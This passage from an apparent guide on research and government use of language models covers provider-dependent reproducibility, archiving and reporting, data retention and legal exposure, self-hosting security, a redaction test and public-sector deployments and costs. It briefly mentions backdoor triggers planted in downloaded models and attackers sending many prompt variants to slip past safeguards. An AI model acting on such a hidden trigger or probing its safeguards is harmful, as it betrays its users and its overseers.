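The choice of program made almost no difference to the two Qwen3 models, but running the last model in Ollama lowered its score by 16.6 points. Its answers differed from the reference on 27% of the questions.

Pape and colleagues traced most of this to two default settings. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt, and it penalised the model for repeating tokens. Turning off the penalty raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points, and removing the extra token raised it by 7.4. A repetition penalty is a bad idea in arithmetic because a model often has to write the same number again. It could do similar harm when a model labels ten texts at once and several in a row deserve the same label.

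Users can correct these settings if they know about them. Smaller differences remain because each program adds numbers in a different order. Prompt caching, which reduces the processing needed for long codebooks, also changes the order. Turning caching off in Ollama raised the DeepSeek model's score on the science test GPQA by 3.5 points. The test has only 198 questions, so this is a net change of seven answers.

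Higton and colleagues found perfect repeatability on their own hardware, but Pape and colleagues did not always find it. They ran each combination twelve times, and most gave the same mathematics and science scores every time. With vLLM, however, the science score of a reasoning version of Qwen3 30B varied by about 2.6 points around its average. A team should therefore test repeatability on its own machine before reporting that its results are repeatable.

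### When changing the host changed a finding

Differences between hosts have undermined a published result. The AI researcher Arun Jose reported in a 2025 paper that some reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, write partly illegible reasoning before their answers. Jose had used R1 through OpenRouter. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) reran the R1 experiment with Jose's code and changed only the hosting company, from Targon to Novita.

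The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to about 2.3. Jose had rated 29% of the original samples above 7, but none of the new samples scored above 5. The model also got fewer questions wrong, 29% instead of 40%, which suggests that Targon's copy was the faulty one. Both companies appear to have run the model at 8 bits, so filtering providers by quantisation would not have revealed the problem. Jose replied that the result was convincing and that the paper did not support some of its claims with good evidence.

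Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes another case, in which the results of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition varied surprisingly depending on which company hosted it. Paying more does not reliably avoid the problem. A July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider might invalidate your ...*, compares companies that host Llama 3.3 70B. The most expensive one ran it at 8 bits, while a cheaper one ran it at the original 16.

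Hosting companies also drop old models. By the time of nostalgebraist's test, only two companies still offered R1 through OpenRouter, and DeepSeek had removed it from its own API. Anyone can still download R1, but its weights take up about 685 GB, more than the memory of a server with eight H100s.

### Dated versions and saved outputs

Dated versions help make results from proprietary models reproducible, because a script that requests one should get the same model until the company retires it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model and has committed to preserving the weights. According to an audit quoted in the LessWrong discussion, Anthropic does not guarantee in writing that the weights behind a dated name stay the same. But one critic of the audit offered to bet $100 to $1 that the major companies would not secretly swap a model.

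That confidence seems reasonable, but a company can degrade a model by accident. Anthropic acknowledged that bugs affected some of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. In the same discussion, a user reported that Claude always answered one prompt correctly through Amazon Bedrock but only about 70% of the time through Anthropic's API. This is weak evidence because it involves only one prompt, though another user independently saw something similar.

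Model retirement remains the larger problem. Sixty days is shorter than many journals take to review a paper, so a model can become unavailable between submission and publication. An outside team cannot use the weights Anthropic keeps in storage unless the company agrees to run them again.

Publishing the model's outputs solves more of the problem. If the researcher publishes every label, anyone can rerun the statistical analysis, or label a sample by hand to measure the model's errors, even after a proprietary model has been retired. But nobody can use the saved labels to test a different prompt or extend the series to next year's texts.

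A team can continue the series with a newer model, but the switch may create an artificial jump. Suppose the old model labels 20% of articles as negative and the new one labels 23% of the same articles that way. If the team switches in January, negative coverage will seem to rise by three percentage points that month, even if the coverage hasn't changed. The team can measure the jump by relabelling some of the old articles with the new model. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machine, it can choose when to switch.

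### Open models first, and a backup for closed ones

Several groups of social scientists think open models should be the default. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, a comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) argue that proprietary models put the transparency and reproducibility of psychological research at risk. They want psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise what they report.

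In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) advise researchers to start with a small, open model and validate the results. They judge models by validity, reliability, reproducibility and replicability, and argue that other researchers must be able to reproduce the task a model performed before they can reliably replicate a finding. Smaller models make this easier because more teams have the hardware to run them.

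Stoltz and colleagues also distrust published benchmark scores as a reason to choose a larger model. They cite a team that re-examined seven papers that each reported that a training method had improved a model's reasoning. The improvements vanished because the papers had underreported how well the models did before training. Stoltz and colleagues suggest that such gaps can come from the wording of the prompt or from the way a program reads the answers. Researchers therefore have to test the whole procedure on their own texts, whichever model they choose.

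This is good advice as long as the team puts validation ahead of using a small model. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, the smallest Llama models led to wrong conclusions almost as often as random labels did. A team that starts with a small model should move to a larger one if the small one fails on hand-labelled texts. If only a proprietary model passes, the team has a good reason to use it.

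In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024, updated April 2026), Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc propose preparing for the retirement of a proprietary model by naming an open-weight backup in advance and testing whether it labels the texts about as well. They call the ability to reproduce the labels once the original model is unavailable "robust reproducibility."

Before comparing models, they try to fix unclear instructions, unreliable human labels and badly arranged prompts, because a difference that seems to come from the backup model might otherwise come from a vague definition. On six tasks, revising the instructions over several rounds raised the agreement between models and people by 0.1 to 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly.

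They then compared models on nine tasks from management research. On each task where a proprietary model did best, at least one open-weight model was not significantly worse.

This result is encouraging, but it does not prove that the models are equally good. Cheng and colleagues typically recommend samples of 100 to 200 documents. If two models label 150 texts, and only one of them is right on 20% of those texts, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about plus or minus seven percentage points. The test could therefore easily miss a five-point gap. Testing several open-weight models also raises the chance that at least one will pass by luck.

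Two equally accurate models can also lead to different conclusions. If each is right 80% of the time, they can disagree on up to 40% of the texts when their mistakes fall on different ones. A team should run the backup model on the full dataset, or on a large random sample of it, and repeat the final analysis with its labels. If the conclusion stays the same, it matters much less that the original model has been retired.

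### What a paper should archive and report

Journals have begun to ask more of studies that use language models. *Psychological Science* is planning an issue on language models, and its *Special Issue Call for Submissions* requires authors to make their entire pipeline fully reproducible. If that means getting identical outputs again, an author who used a routing service would struggle to meet the standard. In July 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour* published *A Reporting Checklist for Large Language Models in Behavioural Science*, which Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues developed by consensus among more than 70 authors.

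Papers that use open-weight models often omit information needed to reproduce their results. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 papers from leading machine-learning conferences and found 9,018 whose authors had run open-weight models themselves. Three-quarters linked to code or a project page, but 3,860 papers, or 43%, had a code repository that verifiably listed the software it needed. Of the 2,257 papers without any code, 36% named the program that ran the model.

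What a paper needs to report depends on how the team got access to the model. The following table combines the recommendations of Pape and colleagues with those of Michaelov and colleagues:

| Arrangement | What to report |
|---|---|
| Proprietary API | The company, the exact dated model name, the dates of the run, all settings, and any system fingerprint, a code that changes when the company alters its system |
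| Hosted open-weight model | The same details for the hosting company, plus the quantisation if it states one |
| Hosted open-weight model through a routing service | The routing rules, the company that answered each request, and whether the service could retry a failed request elsewhere |
| Self-hosting on rented or owned GPUs | The exact weights file, where and when the team downloaded it, its quantisation, the program and its version, the GPU, all settings, and the template that formats the prompt |

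A self-hosting team can save most of this automatically by publishing a container, a file that packages the program with the other software it needs. The team should also keep a copy of the weights, and share it if the licence allows, because a developer can remove them from a download site. A model with 31 billion weights takes about 16 GB at 4 bits per weight, which fits on a cheap memory stick, but the largest open-weight models need terabytes.

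Whatever the arrangement, the team should archive the codebook, the full prompts, the human labels, the analysis code and the model's raw responses. Raw responses take up little space. In the earlier example of 100,000 newspaper articles, they came to 5 million tokens, or roughly 20 MB of text. If the team cannot publish the texts because of copyright or confidentiality, it can often still publish the labels with an identifier for each document.

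Raw responses are worth keeping because they can reveal errors that the authors never suspected. Jose's settings let OpenRouter use either of two hosting companies. Jose had published the response files with the code, so nostalgebraist could see that every request had gone to Targon and knew to compare Targon's copy of R1 with another.

A team should also measure how stable its labels are. At the end of the project, it can resend a few hundred of the texts with the same prompt and settings and report how many labels changed. For 300 articles of the length used earlier, this costs about $8 with Claude Fable 5.2 and 10 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5.

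## Does running a model in-house protect confidential data?

Running a model in-house keeps confidential text away from AI companies, which then cannot store it, read it or train on it. It does not protect the text from an intruder on the team's own server, or from a researcher who publishes too much of it. If the team rents the server, a foreign court may also be able to order the company that owns it to hand over the text.

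### One survey answer in four arrangements

Suppose a European hospital asks former patients about their recovery, and one writes that she lost her job at the village school after her operation in March. She gives no name, but her neighbours would recognise her. A researcher wants a model to label the answer by topic.

| Arrangement | Who could read the answer | Retention | Use in training | Courts that could demand it, besides the hospital's own |
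|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary API | The provider's authorised staff, mainly if a safety filter flags it | Usually 30 to 55 days, longer if flagged | On paid services, only if the customer agrees | Those of the provider's country: the United States for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Hosted open-weight model | The hosting company's staff, under its own terms | Depends on the host | Depends on the host | Those of the host's country |
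| Self-hosting on rented GPUs | The team and, in principle, the cloud company | Until the team deletes it | Only if the team trains a model on it | Those of the cloud company's country |
| Self-hosting on owned hardware | The team and its system administrators | Until the team deletes it | Only if the team trains a model on it | None |

The confidentiality of data depends on who runs the model, not who made it. A hospital that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own server sends nothing to DeepSeek, but if it uses DeepSeek's API, it sends its prompts to a company in China.

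A request-routing service sends data through at least one more company, and possibly many. In the manifesto experiment by Higton and colleagues, OpenRouter passed the requests on to 33 hosting companies. This did no harm because the manifestos were already published, but a hospital would have to know and approve every company that received a patient's answer.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep

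OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't train their models on text from paying API customers unless the customer agrees, but they store much of it temporarily to look for misuse. OpenAI keeps prompts and answers in its abuse logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic normally deletes them within 30 days, but it can keep text that its filters flag as a violation for two years and the filter's score for seven, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives a storage period of 55 days for the Gemini API, the company's service for developers. On Google Cloud, Google logs prompts to most of its own models only if a filter flags them as suspicious, and keeps those for up to 90 days. Customers that have signed a master agreement, as a large public body may well have, are exempt from this logging.

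A project on incitement to violence, or on statements by victims of abuse, could easily set off the filters that flag text. The company would then keep the most sensitive texts the longest, and its staff might read them.

Free services are riskier. Google may train models on data it handles under its terms for unpaid services, and in *Data logging and sharing* it tells users who share data on those terms to leave out personal or confidential data. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* applies the paid terms to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK even when they pay nothing.

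Organisations with confidential data can ask OpenAI or Anthropic for zero data retention, which means the company does not store prompts or answers after replying. Each company decides which organisations get it. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety filters and may keep flagged text.

Anthropic no longer offers zero retention as standard on its strongest models. Since 9 June 2026 it has kept prompts and answers on these models, which now include Claude Fable 5.2, for 30 days, whichever cloud the customer uses. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt to try to get one past the safeguards. By default no employee can read the stored text, but a small group of reviewers can open it in certain cases, such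 as when a filter flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says some customers can get a temporary exemption while Anthropic introduces a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud.

OpenAI announced a similar system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Software looks for patterns across a customer's requests, and OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from individual customers for specific models after written notice.

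Buying a model through another company can change the data terms. For several OpenAI model families on Google Cloud, including the cheap Luna, Google logs all prompts and answers for up to 30 days unless the model's developer approves an exemption. Anthropic states that text retained on Google Cloud stays there, but Google states that customers of the older Fable 5 must agree to share it with Anthropic. A hospital should get this contradiction resolved in writing before it sends any patient's answer.

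Zero retention also rules out the batch discount, because both Anthropic and OpenAI store batch jobs. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a storage period of 29 days, and OpenAI keeps the jobs until the customer deletes them. In the earlier example of 100,000 articles, giving up the discount raises the bill for Claude Haiku 5.5 from $8.60 to $17.20, which is a small price for confidentiality. The greater danger is that a script submits a batch job by mistake, because Anthropic does not block these jobs for customers with zero retention and will store the text.

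American agencies can buy a separate service, Claude for Government. In *Get started with Claude for Government*, Anthropic promises encryption and no training on agencies' conversations by default. It also offers to explain to each agency how its data is retained under its own configuration.

### Processor contracts and transfers from Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the hospital is the controller of the survey answer because it decides why and how to use it. A company that handles the answer on the hospital's behalf is a processor. The two need a written contract that requires the processor to act only on the hospital's instructions. A cloud company that rents out GPUs is normally a processor too. If the hospital uses its own hardware, it needs no such contract to run the model, but it still needs a legal basis for the analysis. Health data also has extra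 protection.

The data processor for a model can depend on where the customer buys it. Anthropic is the processor for a customer that buys Claude directly, while Amazon is the processor for one that buys it through Amazon Bedrock. A hospital that already has a data protection contract with Amazon may find Bedrock easier.

The GDPR also restricts sending personal data out of Europe. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* describes two common ways to do it lawfully. The European Commission can decide that another country gives "essentially equivalent" protection, or the sender and the recipient can sign standard contractual clauses, which are terms the Commission has approved. The Commission's current decision on the United States dates from 2023 and covers companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. More than 3,700 organisations have joined.

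That decision is now disputed. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the framework. The privacy group noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling destroys the framework's legal basis, because EU treaties require independent oversight and the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC's independence 259 times. EU and US officials disagree with noyb, Duball (2026) reported in November in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. They say that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and that the ruling does not affect standard contractual clauses.

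The officials were defending their own agreement, and noyb's honorary chair, Max Schrems, is preparing to challenge it in court, so neither side is neutral. The framework is valid for now, but the EU's top court has annulled both of its predecessors and an appeal against this one is pending, so a multi-year project should not depend on it alone. Standard contractual clauses are a useful but incomplete backup, because the same court held in 2020 that anyone who uses them must also check whether the recipient's country protects the data well enough.

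Processing the text in Europe avoids part of the problem. OpenAI can store and process it there for customers it has approved for tighter retention controls. The offer is weaker for a British ministry, because OpenAI can store text in the UK but may process it elsewhere.

### When a US court wants data stored in Europe

American courts can reach text stored on a European server if an American company runs the server. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction wherever they store it, as ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* explains. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director, Anton Carniaux, to guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French public bodies' data to the US government without French consent. Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened, according to heise online's *Not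 sovereign*.

The same law applies to a GPU in Frankfurt rented from Amazon. Encrypting the disks helps if the team keeps the keys, but the machine has to decrypt the text to process it, which leaves the text exposed in memory unless special hardware protects it. TNO therefore includes infrastructure in its criteria for a European model, which should run on European machines or through providers certified to meet EU requirements.

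How much this matters depends on the text. US authorities are very unlikely to order the disclosure of one patient's account of her recovery, but a government preparing for trade talks with Washington has more reason to worry.

Zero retention reduces the risk because a company cannot hand over what it has not stored. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs it would normally delete, as evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. The order covered ordinary API customers but not those with zero retention.

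### Patient notes and official statistics

In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA applies to hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient records for them. A hospital must sign a business associate agreement with a model provider before sending it patient notes. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer one.

Anthropic lets eligible customers accept its standard agreement in their account settings. Its API then rejects requests that use features the agreement doesn't cover, including batch processing. The agreement also doesn't cover Claude on Amazon Bedrock, where the hospital has to rely on Amazon's terms. The hospital must also keep patient details out of the template that sets the format of the model's answer, because Anthropic caches that template separately and with less protection.

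A hospital can avoid these rules by removing everything that could identify a patient, but HIPAA's standard list of identifiers includes much more than names. It also covers dates more precise than a year, so the words "in March" alone would keep the survey answer from counting as de-identified.

Statistical offices have a stricter duty. They promise to use answers to official surveys only for statistics, and the law often requires people and companies to respond. EU law forbids offices from disclosing data that would identify a respondent, even indirectly. In the United States, an employee who wilfully discloses such data can be imprisoned for up to five years. US agencies may let contractors handle the data as their agents, but the contractors then face the same penalties. A standard API contract does not make an AI company's staff agents of a statistical office.

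### The UK trade department's private cloud

Some of the text that the UK Department for Business and Trade handles could reveal its position in trade negotiations or contain personal data from businesses. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the department set up open-weight models for its analysts. The analysts wanted to find topics in free trade agreements, extract data from long documents, analyse large numbers of consultation responses and measure the tone of parliamentary debates. Some teams had already used open models, but only on ordinary processors, which are too slow for larger models.

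The department now runs models on GPUs through SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service. The machines are in a private section of Amazon's cloud, cut off from the public internet, and only authorised users can reach them. A first trial with 15 users found no critical issues and drew positive feedback. These results are encouraging about usability, but this kind of trial does not test whether an attacker could get in.

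A department that runs a model on a machine rented from Amazon chooses the model and controls the machine, so no model developer receives the text, as one could through a public API. Unlike a department that owns its machine, however, it relies on hardware owned by Amazon, which must obey US orders. Renting therefore protects a negotiating position far better from an analyst who might carelessly paste it into ChatGPT than from the US government.

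Lambert names cost as one of the biggest challenges. Fifteen analysts are unlikely to keep a GPU busy. The department shares its machines between teams, monitors how people use the models, and is testing whether larger models can run on smaller machines. It could also sort its texts by sensitivity, using an API for public texts such as parliamentary debates and signed trade agreements, and keeping its private GPUs for consultation responses and drafts.

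### Can a small local model find sensitive sentences?

Keeping text in-house is of little use if the local model does the work badly. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested how well a local model could find what to black out in documents before their public release, a task that governments often cannot send to an outside company. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold internal advice and opinions given before a decision, so that officials can speak frankly.

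The test used 4,502 sentences from the documents and e-mails of two officials in the Clinton White House. Experts had marked 1,291 of them, or 29%, as deliberative, meaning they contained such advice or opinion. For instance, "You could also announce that you will expand AmeriCorps" is deliberative, while an estimate of how many prisoners wrongly receive benefits is not. The papers were already public, so Larooij and Graus could give them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as well as to a local model, Qwen3.5 9B, running on a single 24 GB GPU.

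They cared more about recall than precision, because releasing a secret does more harm than blacking out a harmless sentence. They therefore used the F2 score, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, plain question | 0.708 | 0.458 | 0.493 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, best of eight prompts | 0.542 | 0.800 | 0.731 |
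| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain question (its best) | 0.554 | 0.808 | 0.740 |
| BERT, trained on labelled sentences | 0.730 | 0.710 | 0.714 |

With a plain question, the local model missed more than half of the deliberative sentences. It nearly matched Gemini when the prompt explained the legal test, asked for step-by-step reasoning and included five examples of the kind of sentence it had got wrong before. Having other copies of the model check its answers made the results worse, and recall fell to 0.400 when the copies simply gave a second and third opinion.

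With its best prompt, the local model found about ten fewer of the 1,291 deliberative sentences than Gemini did, so keeping the documents in-house barely reduced accuracy. But neither model is good enough to redact documents without a person. The local model missed about 258 deliberative sentences and wrongly flagged about 870 others. Its F2 score of 0.731 is modest, since a program that flagged every sentence would get 0.67. The score is probably also slightly too high, because Larooij and Graus chose the best of eight prompts using the same sentences they tested the model on.

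BERT, the small trained classifier, has a lower F2 than the local model but a higher F1 (0.720 against 0.646). BERT's scores come from an earlier study that put sentences from the same documents in both the training and test data, which probably raised them. On the hardest group of documents, BERT's recall fell to 0.57, while the local model's was 0.754.

The results come from the papers of only two officials, and the experts judged each sentence without its context. If a local model with a recall of 0.8 removed sensitive sentences before a stronger commercial model processed the rest, a fifth of the sensitive sentences would still go to the company.

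### How text leaks from a local server

A team that hosts its own model takes over all the security work that a provider would otherwise do. The program Ollama, for example, does not require a password, although by default only programs on the same computer can reach it. If a researcher opens it to the network so that colleagues can use it, and the university's firewall does not block outside traffic, anyone on the internet may be able to use the model and perhaps delete it. Ollama also offers models that run on the company's servers, and a user who picks one by mistake sends the text to those servers.

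A more ordinary problem is that copies of the survey answer may end up in the server's log, the labelling script's output folder, a nightly backup and a colleague's downloads. The hospital may then keep the answer longer than a provider that deletes text after 30 days. The team can set the server to record the number and length of requests but not their content, and can delete the working files on a fixed date.

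Published results can also reveal who took part, wherever the model ran. If the model wrote a justification for each label, it may well have repeated identifying details, such as that the patient worked at the village school. Archiving raw responses helps reproducibility, but if the texts are confidential, the team has to keep the responses in a restricted archive. Even labels alone can identify someone. If the team publishes them by village and occupation, and the village has only one teacher, her neighbours learn what she wrote about. A model fine-tuned on confidential answers can memorise passages and reproduce them for anyone who has the weights, so the team should not share that model.

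Some organisations avoid Chinese models for security reasons. That makes sense for a Chinese company's API, but much less for weights on an isolated machine, because weights are only numbers and cannot send text anywhere. However, some downloads include code that runs when the model loads, which a team should read or avoid. A developer could also train a model to misbehave when it meets a certain phrase, and outsiders have no reliable way to find such a trigger. This is a serious concern for a model from any country if it writes software or can send e-mails. A model that only returns labels, on a machine with no route to the internet, could still give wrong answers but could not leak patient data.

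### When a contracted service is safer

A large provider employs people to install security updates, watch for intruders and control access to data, while in many research groups a doctoral student does this between other tasks. *Claude*, published by the UK environment department (Defra), lists the security certifications of one contracted service, including ISO 27001 and FedRAMP High. Few small teams could pass an audit for FedRAMP High, which is the strictest US standard for sensitive but unclassified government data, according to Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government*.

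A certificate shows that auditors have checked a company's security practices, but it does not shorten the company's retention period or exempt it from court orders. For most research data, a badly configured server is probably a greater danger than a US court. A small team without a professional administrator may well protect its respondents better by using a provider that retains no data, under a good contract. The case for running the model in-house is stronger when the law forbids outside processing or when a foreign government would want the text.

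Many universities and hospitals also run secure research environments, where professional staff maintain the machines and check results before researchers can take them out. If such an environment has a GPU, running the model there addresses both the risk of a poorly secured server and the risk of carelessly publishing confidential data. For a small survey, an encrypted laptop with its network connection switched off can be enough. At the speed Hilbig measured for Gemma 4 26B, labelling 5,000 short answers would take about 70 minutes.

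## What have public bodies chosen, and what do they pay?

European governments have mostly built shared platforms in data centres they control or trust, while the US government has bought discounted access to proprietary models. American agencies know what they will pay per user or token. European operators explain who may use their platforms and how the platforms work, but rarely give the cost per user.

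France and the Netherlands considered more than whether a model was open-weight or proprietary. Both tested staff chatbots that ran a proprietary model from the French company Mistral AI on machines outside American control.

| Case | Model and arrangement | Users | Cost made public | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert API, France | Several models on a shared government service | Public bodies that build their own software | None with the service's description | None with the description |
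| AI assistant trial, France | Proprietary Mistral model on a French company's cloud | 10,000 licences | Up to €129,849 from one ministry | Surveys, interviews and a small experiment |
| Vlam-chat, Netherlands | Proprietary Mistral model on government GPUs, as of October 2025 | Eight ministries with about 26,500 staff | Free pilot, with later prices still unknown in October 2025 | Survey of 285 people |
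| GovGPT, Austria | Models in the federal data centre | All federal employees, once it launches | None with the announcement | None with the announcement |
| Statistics Netherlands | Open-weight models on its own GPUs | 70 testers | None | Questionnaires and load tests |
| ChatGPT, United States | Proprietary service | Federal, state, local and tribal governments | No licence fee and half-price tokens until the end of 2028 | Examples chosen by OpenAI |

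### France's shared service and separate assistants

The French government started Albert API in 2024 so that public bodies could add language models to their software without running their own GPUs. A ministry's programmers connect to one interface and choose from several models. The government's videoconferencing, document and spreadsheet tools use the API, according to the OECD's *Albert API* (2026). DualMedia's *Albert*, a weaker source, lists Meta's Llama 3.1 and models from Mistral among those the API uses.

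Albert is meant to stop ministries from paying for the same thing several times, and there is good evidence that they have been doing so. Three government inspectorates compared AI projects across the French state. In *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*, Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues (2026) report more than 140 AI products, with some ministries running none and one running 74. Ministries had separately developed general-purpose assistants, such as GenIAl, MIrAI and PIAG, for the same tasks, summarising and translating.

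Between 2023 and 2025, France's digital directorate, DINUM, committed €8.7 million to AI, the ministries €26.2 million and the public employment service €18.7 million. These sums cover AI of every kind. DINUM and the ministries together averaged under €12 million a year, about 0.3% of the €4.2 billion the state spent on digital technology in 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 25* (2026).

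Cunéo and colleagues warn that the costs of AI are hard to estimate and often exceed forecasts. The state's standard method for judging digital projects, MAREVA 2, leaves out indirect costs and the cost of expanding a project. A ministry that relies on MAREVA 2 could approve an assistant after a cheap pilot and learn only later the cost of providing it to everyone.

DINUM also tested a chatbot for the whole civil service, offering 10,000 licences from December 2025 to June 2026. The chatbot was based on Mistral Medium and ran on the servers of the French cloud company Outscale. The servers meet SecNumCloud, a French security standard that DINUM uses for sensitive data, partly to keep it out of reach of foreign law.

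One payment for the trial is public. In the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), the finance ministry agreed to contribute at most €129,849.19. That is €13 for each of the 10,000 licences, but it is not a usable cost per user because it leaves out whatever DINUM and other ministries paid. The agreement also expired in December 2025, when the trial had barely begun, and does not state how many finance ministry staff would take part.

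The government announced a much larger plan, worth €655 million, on 16 June 2026. About one million of the state's 2.6 million employees will get an assistant, according to Maddyness. The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* notes that the money also has to pay for computing capacity, research and support for businesses. The plan's spending on the assistant is therefore less than about €655 per person.

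### Vlam-chat and GovGPT

The Dutch platform belongs to SSC-ICT, which provides computer services to several ministries. Eight ministries with about 26,500 staff pledged to use its chatbot, Vlam-chat, and to share the cost, according to Digital Government's *Government departments opt for secure SSC-ICT AI chatbot* (2025).

SSC-ICT's *Overzicht vlam.ai* (2025) describes the platform as it was in October 2025. SSC-ICT ran the models on its own GPUs and offered them through a chatbot and an API. The pilot was free, and SSC-ICT did not yet know what it would charge afterwards. It had too few GPUs for everyone, so it gave priority to organisations that had promised money for 2026.

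The chatbot ran on Mistral Medium 3.1, and its setup does not quite match any of the four arrangements described earlier. The text stayed in a government data centre, as it would with an open-weight model on owned hardware. But Mistral had not published the weights, so SSC-ICT presumably needed the company's permission to keep using them.

SSC-ICT could now avoid that restriction without changing supplier. In April 2026 Mistral AI released the weights of Medium 3.5, a newer model with 128 billion weights, under a modified MIT licence. Four GPUs are enough to run it, according to heise online's *Mistral AI*.

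A government platform does not necessarily make a researcher's results easier to reproduce. SSC-ICT tells API users that it chooses the model and may replace it. It promises to keep the request format and to maintain or improve quality for ordinary chat, but it does not guarantee that other uses will still work after a change. A civil servant who labels texts through the platform therefore has the same problem with changing models as an OpenAI customer, although OpenAI does sell dated versions.

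The API would be fast enough for many labelling jobs. Each project could normally send five requests at once, with no daily limit on tokens. If each article took two seconds, 100,000 articles would take about 11 hours.

The rollout has been slower than planned. SSC-ICT expected to launch the service for paying organisations in the first quarter of 2026. In June, three Dutch ministers told parliament that several organisations were still running pilots and that a broad rollout would follow in the second half of the year, after risk assessments (Herbert, Heerma and van Weel (2026), in *Feitelijke vragen Commissie Digitale Zaken bij Jaarverslagen, Slotwetten en Verantwoordingsonderzoeken*). Staff could not yet use Vlam-chat for confidential or privacy-sensitive text, although SSC-ICT had presented that as one of the chatbot's main uses.

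Austria is building something similar. Its federal computing centre, BRZ, runs language models on its own premises for ministries to share. In late March 2026, the ministries agreed on a plan that includes GovGPT, a tool for all federal employees to write texts, summarise documents and search their own collections. BRZ's *Technologie am Radar* (2026) explains that new applications can use the existing machines, so a ministry does not have to start from scratch. When BRZ announced GovGPT, it did not specify the model, the expected number of users or the price.

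The Netherlands is also funding its own model, GPT-NL. In 2023 the government gave TNO and two partners €13.5 million to develop it from scratch. Offering the model to thousands of civil servants would take further money for GPUs and staff.

### Statistics Netherlands builds its own assistant

In December 2023 the Dutch government told its organisations that, in principle, they could not use AI services they had no contract for, such as the public version of ChatGPT. It said such services generally could not be shown to comply with privacy and copyright law. Models that an organisation downloaded and ran itself could fall outside the restriction.

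Statistics Netherlands, the national statistical office, therefore studied only downloadable models (Ponsen, Puts and Toepoel, 2025, *How to cope with innovation and the pace of change*). It ran them on its own GPUs with no internet connection. The restriction applied to services without a contract, so the office may have limited itself more than necessary.

The first versions, in early 2024, were not good enough for the whole organisation because of problems with hardware and software management. The office then gave a chat assistant to 50 people and a coding assistant to 20, and spent two days testing how the GPUs performed under heavy use. Most tests were fully or partly successful. The office had worried that the internal chatbots would disappoint people who were used to commercial ones, but this was not much of a problem for the tasks it tested.

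The project team advised the office to go ahead, buy new, expandable hardware, and have the IT department run the assistants as a service. The team also wanted language-model experts from outside that department to configure the models. Ponsen and colleagues do not report what the hardware or staff cost.

A choice of model can quickly become outdated. The best open model on one ranking was seventh overall in December 2023 and had dropped 90 places six months later.

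### What American agencies pay for ChatGPT

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts for the whole US government. Until August 2025, agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Then GSA (2025) announced that an agency could buy a year's access for $1, regardless of how many employees it had. In September, GSA announced that xAI was offering its Grok models for $0.42 per agency.

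OpenAI's current offer runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028. It waives the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and takes 50% off usage (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). State, local and tribal governments get the same terms. GSA says agencies do not have to place a minimum order or commit to any spending.

For an agency that paid $1, this is a price increase. Suppose it has 1,000 employees who each ask 20 questions a day for 220 working days, with questions and answers as long as in the earlier office chatbot example. If OpenAI bills at half its normal API prices, GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $31,500 a year, or about $120,000 if it also wrote 1,000 reasoning tokens per question. The small GPT-6 Luna, without reasoning, would cost less than $400. Before August 2025, the same agency would have paid $191,000.

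GSA credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and says they have given roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. That is $400 per employee, or about the old price of two ChatGPT Enterprise licences. GSA does not explain how it calculated the savings. If it compared discounted prices with list prices for everyone who got access, the figure is too high, because agencies are unlikely to have bought licences for all of these people at full price.

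There is less evidence of what the contracts have achieved. OpenAI reports that the CDC, the US public health agency, now produces most first drafts of its literature reviews in under 30 minutes instead of days or months, and that Georgia's revenue department digitises a tax form in 15 minutes instead of up to two weeks. These may be real improvements, but OpenAI picked the examples and gives no measure of the quality of the work.

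### A licence for everyone or a shared platform?

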